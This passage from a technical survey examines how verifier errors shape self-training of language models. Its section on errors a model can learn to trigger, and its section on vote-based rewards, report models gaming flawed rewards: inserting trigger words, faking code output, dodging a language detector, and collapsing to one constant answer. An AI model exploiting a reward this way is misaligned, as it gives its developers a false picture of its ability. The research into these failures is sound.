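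A verifier's error rates also depend on the solutions it checks, so one audit at the start of training is not enough. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own output at the start and end of training.

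### Errors that repeat

A verifier's errors can be redrawn or persistent. A redrawn error can change when the verifier checks the same solution again. For example, a language model that judges with some randomness may reject a solution on one check and accept it on the next. A persistent error recurs on every check, as when a unit test misses a bug. The difference has little effect in one round of filtering but a large effect in the next.

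In the earlier example, the model had a solve rate of 0.2 and the verifier accepted 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, so 69% of the filtered data were correct. If the model learns to reproduce its data exactly in each round, its solve rate after the first round is 0.69.

If the verifier's errors are redrawn in the second round, it again accepts 10% of the wrong solutions, which multiplies the odds that a solution is right by nine, and the solve rate reaches 0.95. If the errors are persistent, the model now writes only solutions that the verifier has already accepted. The verifier accepts all of them again, including the wrong ones, so the filter removes nothing.

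| | Solve rate, redrawn errors | Yield, redrawn errors | Solve rate, persistent errors | Yield, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.20 | 26% | 0.20 | 26% |
| After one round | 0.69 | 65% | 0.69 | 100% |
| After two rounds | 0.95 | 86% | 0.69 | 100% |

The verifier's true and false positive rates are 0.9 and 0.1 on the starting model's solutions, but both are 1 on the solutions that the model writes after one round. Persistent errors therefore make the verifier useless as a filter, because it accepts every solution, correct or not. A developer who watched only the yield would see it rise to 100% and could mistake this for a perfect model.

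Real training falls between the two columns because a fine-tuned model doesn't copy its data exactly. It still writes new wrong solutions, and a persistent verifier rejects some of them. But the limit holds for any wrong solution that always passes, because filtering again with the same verifier won't remove it.

Asking the verifier for repeated verdicts corrects errors that vary randomly from one verdict to the next. If the verifier in the example gives three independent verdicts and the developer keeps solutions with at least two approvals, the true positive rate rises to 0.972 and the false positive rate falls to 0.028. At a solve rate of 0.2, precision then rises from 0.69 to 0.90. Requiring all three approvals raises precision to 0.99, but the filter then loses 27% of the correct solutions. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses this method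 with a model that judges its own answers to logic puzzles. The model gives several verdicts on each answer, and a verdict counts only if it has a clear majority. The verdicts became more accurate as the required majority grew.

Rerunning a deterministic test gives the same result, so catching a persistent error requires a different verifier. Even several judges may make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models provided about as much independent information as two.

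Persistent false negatives can remove a problem from the filtered data entirely. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents. Between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. Sampling more solutions to such a task doesn't help, because the program rejects them all.

### Which mistake costs more in a filter

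To compare the two kinds of error, Zhou and colleagues sampled 48 programs for each problem from their lightly trained Qwen3-4B model and built a clean training set of 944 programs that passed every test. To imitate false positives, they replaced a quarter of these with failing programs for the same problems. To imitate false negatives, they hid a quarter, half or three quarters of each problem's correct programs and filled the set from the rest. Every set had 944 programs and the same number for each problem, and they trained on each set with eight random seeds.

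| Verifier error | Change in pass@1 compared with the clean set |
|---|---|
| A quarter of correct programs hidden | −0.15 points |
| Half hidden | +0.16 points |
| Three quarters hidden | −0.03 points |
| A quarter of the set replaced with wrong programs | −1.58 points |
| Half of each quarter-sized error | −0.87 points |

Hiding three quarters of the correct programs had no measurable effect (95% confidence interval −0.74 to +0.63). The mixed set, in which an eighth of the programs were wrong, lost about half as much as the set in which a quarter were wrong. The loss therefore came almost entirely from the false positives.

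Correct programs for a problem are nearly interchangeable, so if the filter rejects one, the developer can train on another. But wrong programs that pass the filter take up places in the training set and teach the model to repeat them.

Zhou and colleagues' test makes false negatives look less harmful than they often are. It hid correct programs at random, so each problem kept a fair sample of them, and generating 48 candidates left enough to fill the set. With three quarters hidden, a developer needs about four times as many candidates to collect the same number of different correct programs. Real false negatives also cluster on certain problems, as in SWE-Gym and in Gureja and colleagues' experiment, where extra tests removed hard problems. That probably explains why Gureja and colleagues gained from recovering rejected programs, while Zhou and colleagues lost nothing by hiding correct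 ones.

The test may also overstate the harm from real false positives. Its wrong programs only had to have valid syntax, while a wrong program that passes a weak test suite is more likely to be nearly right. Zhou and colleagues' results with a partial filter suggest that a model can still learn something from nearly correct programs.

### When the verdict is a reward

In reinforcement learning with GRPO, the verifier's verdict affects every solution, including those that fail, because GRPO weights each one by how far its reward is above or below its group's average. When the verifier rejects a correct solution, a filter only drops it, but GRPO trains the model away from it.

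Suppose all eight solutions in a group are right. With a perfect verifier, they all get a reward of 1, so none is above or below average and the model doesn't change. If the verifier wrongly rejects one, the average falls to 7/8. The rejected solution gets a weight of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each, so training pushes the model strongly away from a correct solution.

Zhou and colleagues repeated their comparison with GRPO. One verifier wrongly accepted a quarter of failing programs, and another wrongly rejected a quarter of passing ones. They trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps with eight seeds on 50 problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

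| Verifier | Groups with identical rewards | Size of the gradient | True solve rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.8% | 0.293 | 69.6% |
| Accepts a quarter of wrong programs | 36.7% | 0.318 | 62.9% |
| Rejects a quarter of right programs | 14.1% | 0.405 | 60.8% |

False negatives produced the largest gradients and the lowest solve rate. False positives did less damage because many groups contained no wrong programs to accept. On new problems, the model trained with false negatives scored 1.9 points lower than the one trained with false positives, but the confidence interval runs from −5.1 to +1.0. The experiment therefore shows that false negatives distort the training signal more than false positives do, but not that they produce a worse model.

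#### The Youden index

The difference t − f is called the Youden index, or J, and its sign sets the direction of training. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and both faulty verifiers here have J = 0.75.

In the Python experiment by Rad and colleagues, accuracy rose or fell depending on the sign of J. They also conclude from a mathematical analysis of GRPO that the size of J affects only how fast the model learns. A verifier with J = 0.5 would need roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one but lead to the same final accuracy. The analysis assumes that every wrong solution has the same chance of passing, that the verifier's errors are drawn afresh each time, and that training can run as long as needed.

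Their formulas also suggest why the costlier error changes with the model's strength. The average gap between the weights that GRPO gives to right and wrong solutions is

J / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of all solutions that the verifier accepts. Two verifiers with the same J can accept very different shares. For the quarter-sized errors in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the formula gives these gaps:

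| | Solve rate 0.2 | Solve rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a quarter of right solutions | 2.10 | 1.53 |
| Accepts a quarter of wrong solutions | 1.53 | 2.10 |

False positives weaken the signal more on hard problems, and false negatives weaken it more on easy ones. The experiments are consistent with this. Rad and colleagues' model was still getting most problems wrong, and Gupta and Joshi report that, at J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 with a perfect verifier. Zhou and colleagues' model was getting most of its training problems right, and false negatives lowered its solve rate slightly more than false positives did.

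J is a poor guide to choosing a filter, because precision depends on the ratio of t to f. A verifier that accepts 30% of right solutions and 0.1% of wrong ones has a J of 0.3, while one that accepts 90% and 10% has a J of 0.8. But at a solve rate of 0.2, the first verifier's filtered data are 99% correct, compared with 69% for the second. The first is better for filtering if the developer can generate enough candidates, and the second gives a stronger signal for reinforcement learning.

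### How much random noise a model tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors by training Qwen3-8B on MBPP with GRPO. At a chosen rate, they flipped every test result for a group of solutions, from pass to fail or fail to pass. They drew new errors each time a problem came up. Scores on 90 validation problems stayed within one point of the clean result up to a flip rate of 20% and within about two points at 30%. The best score in each run was about 8 points lower than with clean rewards at 40%, and 30 points lower at 50%.

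The tolerance depends partly on the kind of noise. Flipping a whole group reverses its weights exactly, so with a flip rate of r the average signal is 1 − 2r times the clean one. At a 20% flip rate, the signal keeps its direction and 60% of its strength. Flipping the results of individual solutions does more harm because it mixes up their order within the group. At a 10% flip rate, the final score was 86.3% with individual flips and 88.3% with whole-group flips, compared with 88.4% without noise. Plesner and colleagues also warn that their confidence intervals include larger losses, with the interval at a 20% flip rate running from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

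Zhou and colleagues and Gupta and Joshi both cite the paper by Plesner and colleagues as advice to favour precision over recall, but Plesner and colleagues caution against that reading in the current version. They varied the two error rates separately, but a false negative turned every reward in a group to 0, and a false positive turned every reward in a group to 1. Either way all the rewards were equal, so the model learned nothing from that group. Swapping the two rates made no difference to the training signal, so the experiment can't show which error is worse.

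They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 87.1%, close to the 90.0% with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 70.4%, and the true score later fell even as the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one had lower precision, meaning that a larger share of the programs it accepted were wrong. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differ in more than precision.

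### Errors a model can learn to trigger

A model cannot exploit random errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied errors that depend on what the solution contains. They trained two small models on sums with several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly, and then deliberately added a flaw to the verifier.

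False negatives of this kind only delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used a common mathematical notation, the models stopped using it and then improved as usual. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English did not stop them from improving. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector.

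False positives were much worse. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, nearly every answer earned a reward within about 50 steps, and accuracy stopped rising. Accepting any answer that contained the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. When the verifier accepted any answer that contained "python", the models began to write code with an invented output instead of doing the calculation, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

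The two trigger words encourage different kinds of answers. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average weight that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing the trigger. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the rest and negative if they tend to be worse. A common trigger with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while a common trigger with a positive one led to a plateau. Models rarely learned to use a trigger that was both rare and harmful.

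A low error rate at the start therefore doesn't guarantee good results. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near-misses by allowing only answers that were too high, or only those that were too low. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the original, but it gave worse results, apparently because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate every sum. A high J at the start doesn't guarantee good results either, because a model can change its answers until J falls to zero or below.

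In Egashira and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, using a perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough for runs that would otherwise have plateaued to improve later instead. Preventing a collapse took a perfect verifier on every second step. They did not test filtering, but it should have the same weakness over several rounds, since each round would add more solutions containing the trigger.

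### Natural errors in real tests

The errors in Egashira and colleagues' experiment were artificial and easy to learn, while Zhang's leaky-test experiment used flaws already present in MBPP's tests. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before seeing the results. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO for 400 steps, using the original tests as the reward in one set of runs and the extra tests in another, with five seeds per set.

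The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but barely affected the model's ability. On held-out problems, the model trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher than the one trained without them. The upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, below the limit of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives stayed at about 15%.

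The model didn't learn to exploit the weak tests, probably because there was no single trick to learn. In the group of false positives that Zhang examined most closely, all 55 programs were different. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program as the trained one. A right and a wrong program that both pass get the same weight within a group, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. The result covers only small models and short training runs, and a more capable model might find weaknesses that this one missed.

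A small audit predicted where the false positives would occur. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem, took those that passed the original tests, and measured how many failed the extra ones. On problems the audit flagged, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. A developer could use the same audit before filtering to decide which problems need better tests.

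Persistent errors that a model can't exploit may still do gradual damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had given. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. They conclude from this and similar work that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used Qwen, mostly on mathematics.

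Zhang and colleagues' SWE-Gym experiment supports the view that false negatives matter more than false positives in reinforcement learning. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of the same difficulty. The audit had removed or repaired tasks whose tests reject correct fixes. The model trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks. Adding new tests that caught about a quarter of the false positives made no detectable difference, although catching more of them might have.

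Dropping the tasks that the model never solved did not help either. Those tasks had the most faulty tests, but GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every solution fails. The damage came from tasks the model sometimes solved, where a faulty test rewarded correct fixes that happened to match its hidden requirement and penalised other correct fixes. About a fifth of the groups that produced a training signal came from such tasks, and a filter based on pass rates keeps them.

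## How many problems the filtered data cover

Besides removing wrong solutions, a strict filter can remove whole problems from the training data. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty, eight samples usually contain no correct solution, and none are kept. A problem that the model nearly always solves keeps most of its eight samples, so the filtered data overrepresent problems the model can already solve.

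### The coverage formula

A candidate is both right and accepted with probability pt, where p is the model's solve rate on the problem and t is the verifier's true positive rate. If the developer draws K independent samples, the chance that none of them is both right and accepted is (1 − pt)^K. The chance that the filtered data contain at least one right solution to the problem is therefore

1 − (1 − pt)^K

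With t = 0.9, this gives:

| Solve rate p | Covered with 8 samples | Covered with 32 samples | Right solutions kept from 8 samples, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31% | 77% | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 99.8% | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 5.8 |

Before filtering, each problem supplies eight candidates. Afterwards, the easiest of the three supplies sixteen times as many right solutions as the hardest.

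A developer sees only which solutions the verifier accepted, and some of those are wrong. If the verifier also accepts 10% of wrong solutions, it accepts 14% of all candidates on the hardest problem. Eight samples then have a 70% chance of including at least one accepted solution, but only a 31% chance of including an accepted solution that is correct. Measured coverage can therefore be much higher than true coverage, especially on hard problems.

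Putting a model's average solve rate into the formula also overestimates how many problems it will solve, because solve rates vary between problems. The lightly trained Qwen3-4B that Zhou and colleagues used had a pass@1 of 20.4% on new problems. If it had solved every problem 20.4% of the time, it would have solved 84% of them at least once in eight tries, but it solved only 41.5%. Many problems must have had solve rates close to zero.

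### What extra samples cost and what they add

If a model solves a problem with probability p and the filter accepts a correct solution with probability t, it takes 1/(pt) samples on average to get a correct solution that passes the filter. With t = 0.9, that is about 22 samples for a problem with a solve rate of 0.05. A 95% chance of getting at least one such solution takes about 65 samples at that solve rate and about 330 at a solve rate of 0.01.

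Across a whole training set, a filter that accepts a share y of candidates (its yield) needs an average of 1/y candidates for each one it keeps. In the video game task, the yield of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 4.6% to 9.8% and then 17.5% over successive rounds, so the number of projects it had to write for each accepted one fell from about 22 to 6. This average doesn't show how many candidates the problems that remain uncovered would need, and those problems tend to be the hardest.

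Zhou and colleagues tested whether extra samples are worth the money by building four training sets of 900 programs each. The sets used either the first 8 samples per problem or all 32, with either the strict or the partial filter. They trained on each set with eight seeds and tested on 150 new problems. The table gives pass@1 in points relative to the weakest combination.

| Filter | 8 samples per problem | 32 samples per problem |
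|---|---|---|
| Partial | 0 | +0.31 |
| Strict | +2.09 | +3.71 |

Going from 8 to 32 samples added 1.62 points with the strict filter (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 2.60). With the partial filter it added 0.31 points, which is not distinguishable from zero (−0.47 to +1.17). The strict filter with 8 samples also beat the partial filter with 32 by 1.78 points, using a quarter of the generation and testing.

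All four sets were the same size, so extra samples didn't help by adding more data. They probably helped by covering problems that 8 samples had missed. With the partial filter, the data for those extra problems include flawed programs. If the partial set excluded programs that passed every test, as in the earlier three-filter comparison, the experiment understates how much extra samples would help a developer who keeps those programs too.

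This result seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that hiding three quarters of the correct programs did no harm. In the coverage formula, when pt is small, cutting t to a quarter lowers coverage about as much as cutting K to a quarter. With 48 samples and a solve rate of 0.05, hiding three quarters of the correct solutions would normally cut the chance of covering the problem from 91% to 45%. But that experiment gave each problem the same number of programs whichever correct ones were hidden, so no problem could drop out. Lower recall does no harm as long as every problem can still fill its quota. If a verifier rejects the only correct solution to a problem, the filtered data no longer cover that problem, just as if the model had never solved it.

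### The lean towards easy problems

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a public set of filtered solutions that GPT-3.5 had written to the training problems in MATH. The hardest of the five difficulty levels has the most problems, but the filtered data contained no solution to 51.1% of the problems at that level. Solutions to problems at that level made up only 10.5% of the data.

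Repeating the cycle of generating, filtering and training can strengthen the bias toward easy problems. Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, trained Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, on its own solutions to mathematics problems with pictures. The original problems were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty. In the filtered data, about half of the solutions were to problems at the easiest level and 1.5% were to problems at the hardest. Over five rounds, the model's solutions to the hardest problems also shrank by more than half, to an average of 136 tokens, and some correct answers came with no reasoning.

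Problems that rarely enter the training data at first tend to remain rare in later rounds. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) counted how often each question entered the training data on six reasoning datasets. Of the 25% of questions trained on least, 72.4% were still in that group three rounds later. On one science test, hard questions entered the data once or twice in ten rounds, while easy ones entered 10 to 13 times.

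Repeated rounds of filtering and training can add new problems to the data even while most of the training is still on problems covered earlier. In Zhou and colleagues' programming experiment, the number of covered training problems rose from 527 of 1,500 to 660 after one round, because the improved model solved more problems.

Tong and colleagues' main experiment gives good evidence that the lean toward easy problems does harm, because its three training sets were the same size, about 590,000 solutions each. The first came from sampling every problem equally often. For the second, they kept sampling until each problem had 40 correct solutions. For the third, they collected more correct solutions for problems with a higher failure rate, up to 192 each. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

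| Model trained | Equal samples | Equal right solutions | More for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The smaller general models gained about 4.5 points, and the others about one. The solutions came from a different model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, which can solve about 90% of competition problems within 100 tries. A weaker model generating its own solutions would run out of correct ones sooner. Even with DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, the researchers drew about 150 million samples, which took 160 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor.

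One solution per problem may not be enough. When Tong and colleagues gave every easy problem at least one new solution, accuracy on GSM8K rose by about 8 points for small training sets. Doing the same for hard problems barely helped on MATH. A problem with one solution counts toward coverage as much as a problem with forty, so coverage can overstate how well the data represent hard problems.

### Rebalancing the solutions already sampled

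The remedy that takes the least compute is to cap the number of solutions per problem, as ReST-EM does. Guo and colleagues compared a cap of four with three other methods. The first repeats existing correct solutions until every covered problem has the same number. The second draws new samples for each problem in proportion to how often the model failed on it. The third, guided resampling, takes a correct solution to a problem the model seldom solves and has the model finish it again from several intermediate steps. The table gives average accuracy on three tests after five rounds.

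| Method | Qwen2-VL-7B, 8 samples | Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 samples | InternVL2.5-4B, 8 samples | InternVL2.5-4B, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every right solution | 41.0% | 41.4% | 48.3% | 49.6% |
| At most four per problem | 41.8% | 42.4% | 49.4% | 47.9% |
| Repeat to equal numbers | 42.8% | 42.3% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| Extra samples after failures | 42.5% | 42.0% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Guided resampling | 42.3% | 43.9% | 50.8% | 50.0% |

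The cap helped in three cases and hurt in the fourth. For Qwen with 16 samples, a cap of four did better than a cap of two or eight. Repeating examples makes the training set larger and a cap makes it smaller, so some of the gain from repetition could come from the extra training steps. The cap, repetition and guided resampling all need at least one correct solution to a problem, so they can't add problems that the model never solved.

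Removing near-duplicates also limits how many solutions each problem contributes. Yuan and colleagues kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, which prevents an easy question with a single obvious method from filling the data. This may partly explain why distinct solutions beat the full set for most of their models. A few repeats seem harmless, since Zhou and colleagues saw no drop in performance when they repeated a quarter of their correct programs.

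Variety can also fall because the model itself becomes more uniform. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STaR*, found that filtering on the final answer alone steadily reduced the variety of a model's correct solutions. They retuned the sampling temperature and the filter's threshold every 500 training steps, choosing the settings with the highest average of this score per problem:

min(n′ / n*, 1) · n′ / n

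The filter keeps n solutions, of which n′ are correct and distinct, and the developer wants n* per problem. The first factor stops growing once a problem has enough solutions, so settings that only add solutions to easy problems gain nothing. The second factor penalises wrong solutions that pass the filter.

The chosen temperature rose from 0.5 at the start to about 1.1 later. Mistral-7B reached 27.8% accuracy on MATH, compared with 23.2% for the same loop with fixed settings, and its pass@32 was 67.2%, up from 62.6%. Both loops also used a second model to score each reasoning step. On programming problems, where Zeng and colleagues used only unit tests, the gain in pass@1 was 2.3 points.

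### Extra samples and hints for hard problems

To add a problem that the model never solved, a developer has to sample more or make the problem easier. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, compared both approaches over four rounds. They drew eight samples per problem, then resampled the problems that the model got right less than half the time. These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, with accuracy averaged over three mathematics tests:

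| What the model got on hard problems | Samples drawn | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.24 million | 52.6% | 21.5% |
| Up to 64 more tries | 1.11 million | 77.1% | 23.7% |
| Up to 128 more tries | 1.67 million | 80.7% | 23.8% |
| The answer as a hint | 0.37 million | 99.0% | 23.4% |
| The full reference solution as a hint | 0.34 million | 99.9% | 24.3% |
| A larger model's comments on its failed attempt | 0.36 million | 96.3% | 25.0% |
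| The first steps of the reference solution | 0.38 million | 82.0% | 25.9% |

Hints covered more problems than brute force, using about a quarter as many samples. But the most accurate model came from the hint with the lowest coverage, and that same hint was best for three of the four models tested. In the problem about Bella's stamps, the hint method would first let the model try alone. After repeated failures, it would tell the model that Bella buys 20 truck stamps and let it work out the rest.

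Stronger hints probably help less because they weaken the filter. Checking against an answer key can't catch a solution that copies its answer from the prompt, so the hint raises the false positive rate. Ding and colleagues also found that models shown the full solution tended to skip steps. Hints raised coverage and accuracy for STaR on a multiple-choice test, but Koh and colleagues turned hints off for mathematics because they made results worse.

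If reference solutions exist, the developer can also add one for each problem the model failed to solve. Ding and colleagues found that this improved results at every sampling budget they tried. It helped most with one or two samples per problem, where training on filtered data alone had done worse than training on the human-written solutions. With so few samples, the filtered set was also smaller than the human-written one, so low coverage may not be the only reason it did worse.

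#### How hard is too hard

Drawing more samples for the hardest problems isn't always the best use of the budget. Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HS-STaR*, drew 100 samples per problem from Qwen2.5-3B and sorted the problems by solve rate. Training only on problems with solve rates between 12.5% and 87.5% worked slightly better than training on all of them, while training only on easier or only on harder problems was clearly worse. Using the whole sampling budget on the middle group gave the best result.

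The training used DPO, which needs a right and a wrong solution to each problem, so problems that the model always or never solves contribute nothing. This favours the middle group. But the toy model gives a similar result for plain filtering. If the model solves a problem with probability p, each right sample pushes it by 1 − p, so the average push per sample is p(1 − p). This is about 0.05 when p is 0.05, 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.16 when p is 0.8.

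Accepted solutions to hard problems are also less reliable. With the verifier from the earlier examples, about two thirds of them are wrong at a solve rate of 0.05. Koh and colleagues saw this effect when they prioritized neglected and difficult questions. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they found about 9% more solutions that reached a right answer through flawed reasoning. Average accuracy on six tests fell from 75.9% to 68.3%, though nearly all of the fall came from one causal reasoning test, where accuracy dropped from 94.2% to 52.4%. The average on the other five fell by less than a percentage point. Mixing in easier questions while the model was still weak raised the six-test average to 77.8%.

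### Dropping correct solutions that look unusual

A filter can also reject solutions for reasons other than correctness. At the 2025 AAAI conference, Jiang, Chan and colleagues, in *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve*, proposed dropping solutions that are unlike human-written ones, even when their answers are right. They measure this with the model's training loss, which is high for text that the model finds surprising. For each solution they compute

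w = (average loss on a small human-written set) / (loss on the solution)

Each solution's score is w, or 1/w if w is below 1. A solution with half the human average loss and one with double that loss both score 2, so the filter removes text that is too predictable as well as text that is too surprising. It keeps the 80% of solutions with the lowest scores. The human-written set is at most 5% of the size of the training set.

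This was tested on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, without an answer key. The model wrote 15 solutions to each question, and a majority vote picked the answer. Average accuracy on six reasoning tests was 22.1% before training, 34.0% after training on all solutions that agreed with the vote, and 40.4% with the extra filter. Accuracy was also 40.4% when a separate reward model chose the 80%, and 38.7% when the model judged its own solutions.

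These results don't show that dropping *correct* solutions helps. The vote lets wrong answers through, and Jiang and colleagues found that solutions with higher scores were generally less likely to be right, so the extra filter also raised precision. A test with an answer key would separate the two effects. The correct solutions with the highest scores had visible faults, such as repetition, missing steps or reasoning that reached the answer by luck. Guo and colleagues have more direct evidence for removing one kind of poor solution, right answers given without any reasoning. Dropping these raised average accuracy from 42.9% to 44.2% in a version of their loop where the model also corrected its failed attempts.

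### When only some problems have a verifier

Many training sets mix problems that have an answer key or tests with problems that have neither. Verified solutions can cover only the first kind, however many samples the developer draws. The developer has to decide whether to train on unchecked solutions to the rest.

The algebra suggests leaving out problems without a verifier. Suppose half the problems have the usual verifier and the model's solve rate is 0.2 on both halves. Filtered solutions to the first half have a precision of 0.69, and raw solutions to the second half have a precision of 0.2. An equal mix of the two has a precision of about 0.45. Under Zhou and colleagues' linear rule, training on that mix would improve the model by 3.3 points, compared with 5.1 points for the same number of solutions drawn only from the verified half. The rule comes from an experiment that held the problems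 fixed, so it doesn't account for any benefit from training on new problems. That benefit would have to be almost two points to close the gap.

Training only on verified problems can still improve a model's performance on other problems. In Zhou and colleagues' game task, the model improved on kinds of games it had never trained on. But those games used the same engine and could fail in the same ways, so there is less reason to expect similar transfer from, for example, problems with numerical answers to written proofs.

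When no verifier is available, a vote among the model's own solutions can replace it, provided that the solutions the vote selects are correct more often than the model's solutions are overall.

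## Filtering without an answer key

The usual substitutes for an answer key or tests are a vote among the model's solutions, a quick check on the form of the answer, and the model's own judgment of its work.

### Majority vote

To filter by vote, a developer samples several solutions to each question, treats the most common final answer as correct, and keeps the solutions that end in it. Jiaxin Huang and others trained a model on solutions chosen this way, using questions without reference answers, in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022). They built on a finding by Wang and others that the most common of many sampled answers is right more often than a single answer.

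Voting works when the wrong answers differ. The four wrong candidates for Bella's stamps end in 37, 27, 64 and 16, so the correct answer, 38, would win even if only two of the eight candidates had reached it. Voting fails when many solutions make the same mistake. Suppose the model always gives either the right answer to a problem or one particular wrong answer. If it is right 60% of the time, a vote among nine samples picks the right answer 73% of the time, and a vote among 33 samples picks it about 88% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, those figures fall to 27% and 12%. Drawing more samples therefore helps only when the right answer is already the more common one. In a set with equal numbers of these two kinds of problem, the vote would be right half the time, the same as the model's solve rate, so filtering would not improve accuracy.

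In practice, filtering by vote may remove few solutions. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared votes with an answer key on 64 mathematics problems. A Qwen3 model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers trusted a vote only if at least half of the eight agreed. Votes met this threshold on 94% of the problems, and 86.7% of the winning answers matched the key. But fewer than a tenth of the solutions with a readable answer disagreed with the vote, so the model must already have been right more than three quarters of the time. Filtering could have raised precision by at most ten percentage points.

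Li and colleagues used the winning solution as a hint to correct the solutions that disagreed with it, and on average this worked at least as well as using reference solutions. They also varied the threshold, the share of solutions that had to agree. Qwen3-8B averaged 43.6% on five mathematics tests before training. After training, it averaged 58.6% with a threshold of 0.3 and 57.1% with 0.5, but only 44.4% with 0.9. With eight solutions, a threshold of 0.9 requires all eight to agree, which leaves none to correct, so the last result is weak evidence about strict voting in general.

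### When a model learns to agree with itself

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the vote as a reward in reinforcement learning. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise.

When the model trained this way on the 12,000 MATH problems, or on 919 problems from past AIME contests, an American mathematics competition, it did as well on new competition problems as the version trained with the answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose as fast as it did with the key for the first few hundred steps. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the accuracy that training with the key eventually reached, and then collapsed.

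The reward jumped as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with a few random words followed by the final answer 1. Because the reward is based on agreement, whether or not the answer is right, all 32 solutions received the full reward. The same thing happened on MATH when training ran for more than two passes through the data, and on DAPO with a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base.

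Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small set of problems with known answers was enough to find the stopping point. They used 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems.
- **Fixing the votes in advance.** When the starting model cast all the votes before training began, training was stable and reached about the same accuracy.
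- **Training on easy problems.** They kept the third of DAPO on which the starting model agreed with itself most. Three passes through this subset caused no collapse, and accuracy was close to that of training with the key on all of DAPO. About 90% of solutions soon matched the vote, which left little to learn from, so the collapse may only have been slower to arrive.

In a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer counts the votes before training starts, so the votes stay fixed. The collapse is therefore mainly a danger for developers who keep updating the votes with the model they are training.

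Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and others proposed in 2025, applies the same reward to the test questions themselves. It can do this because the reward doesn't require known answers. When Shafayat and colleagues tried it, the trained model's vote was only slightly more accurate than the untrained model's. The model did not collapse on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. It settled on one answer to nearly every problem and then learned nothing more, because the rewards were equal.

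Li and colleagues ran the method of Zuo and others on ordinary training problems, giving it as many samples as their own method. Across two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without thinking mode, the change in average score ranged from −0.03 to +0.9 points. The runs lasted only 150 steps, which may be too short to judge the method, but the results are a reason not to expect the doubling in accuracy that Shafayat and colleagues saw with an older model.

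### Checks on the form of the answer

Some wrong answers can be recognised without knowing the right one. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first trained 14-million-parameter models on correct sums of numbers with up to ten digits. In each later round, the models answered problems one digit longer than before, and their answers became training data.

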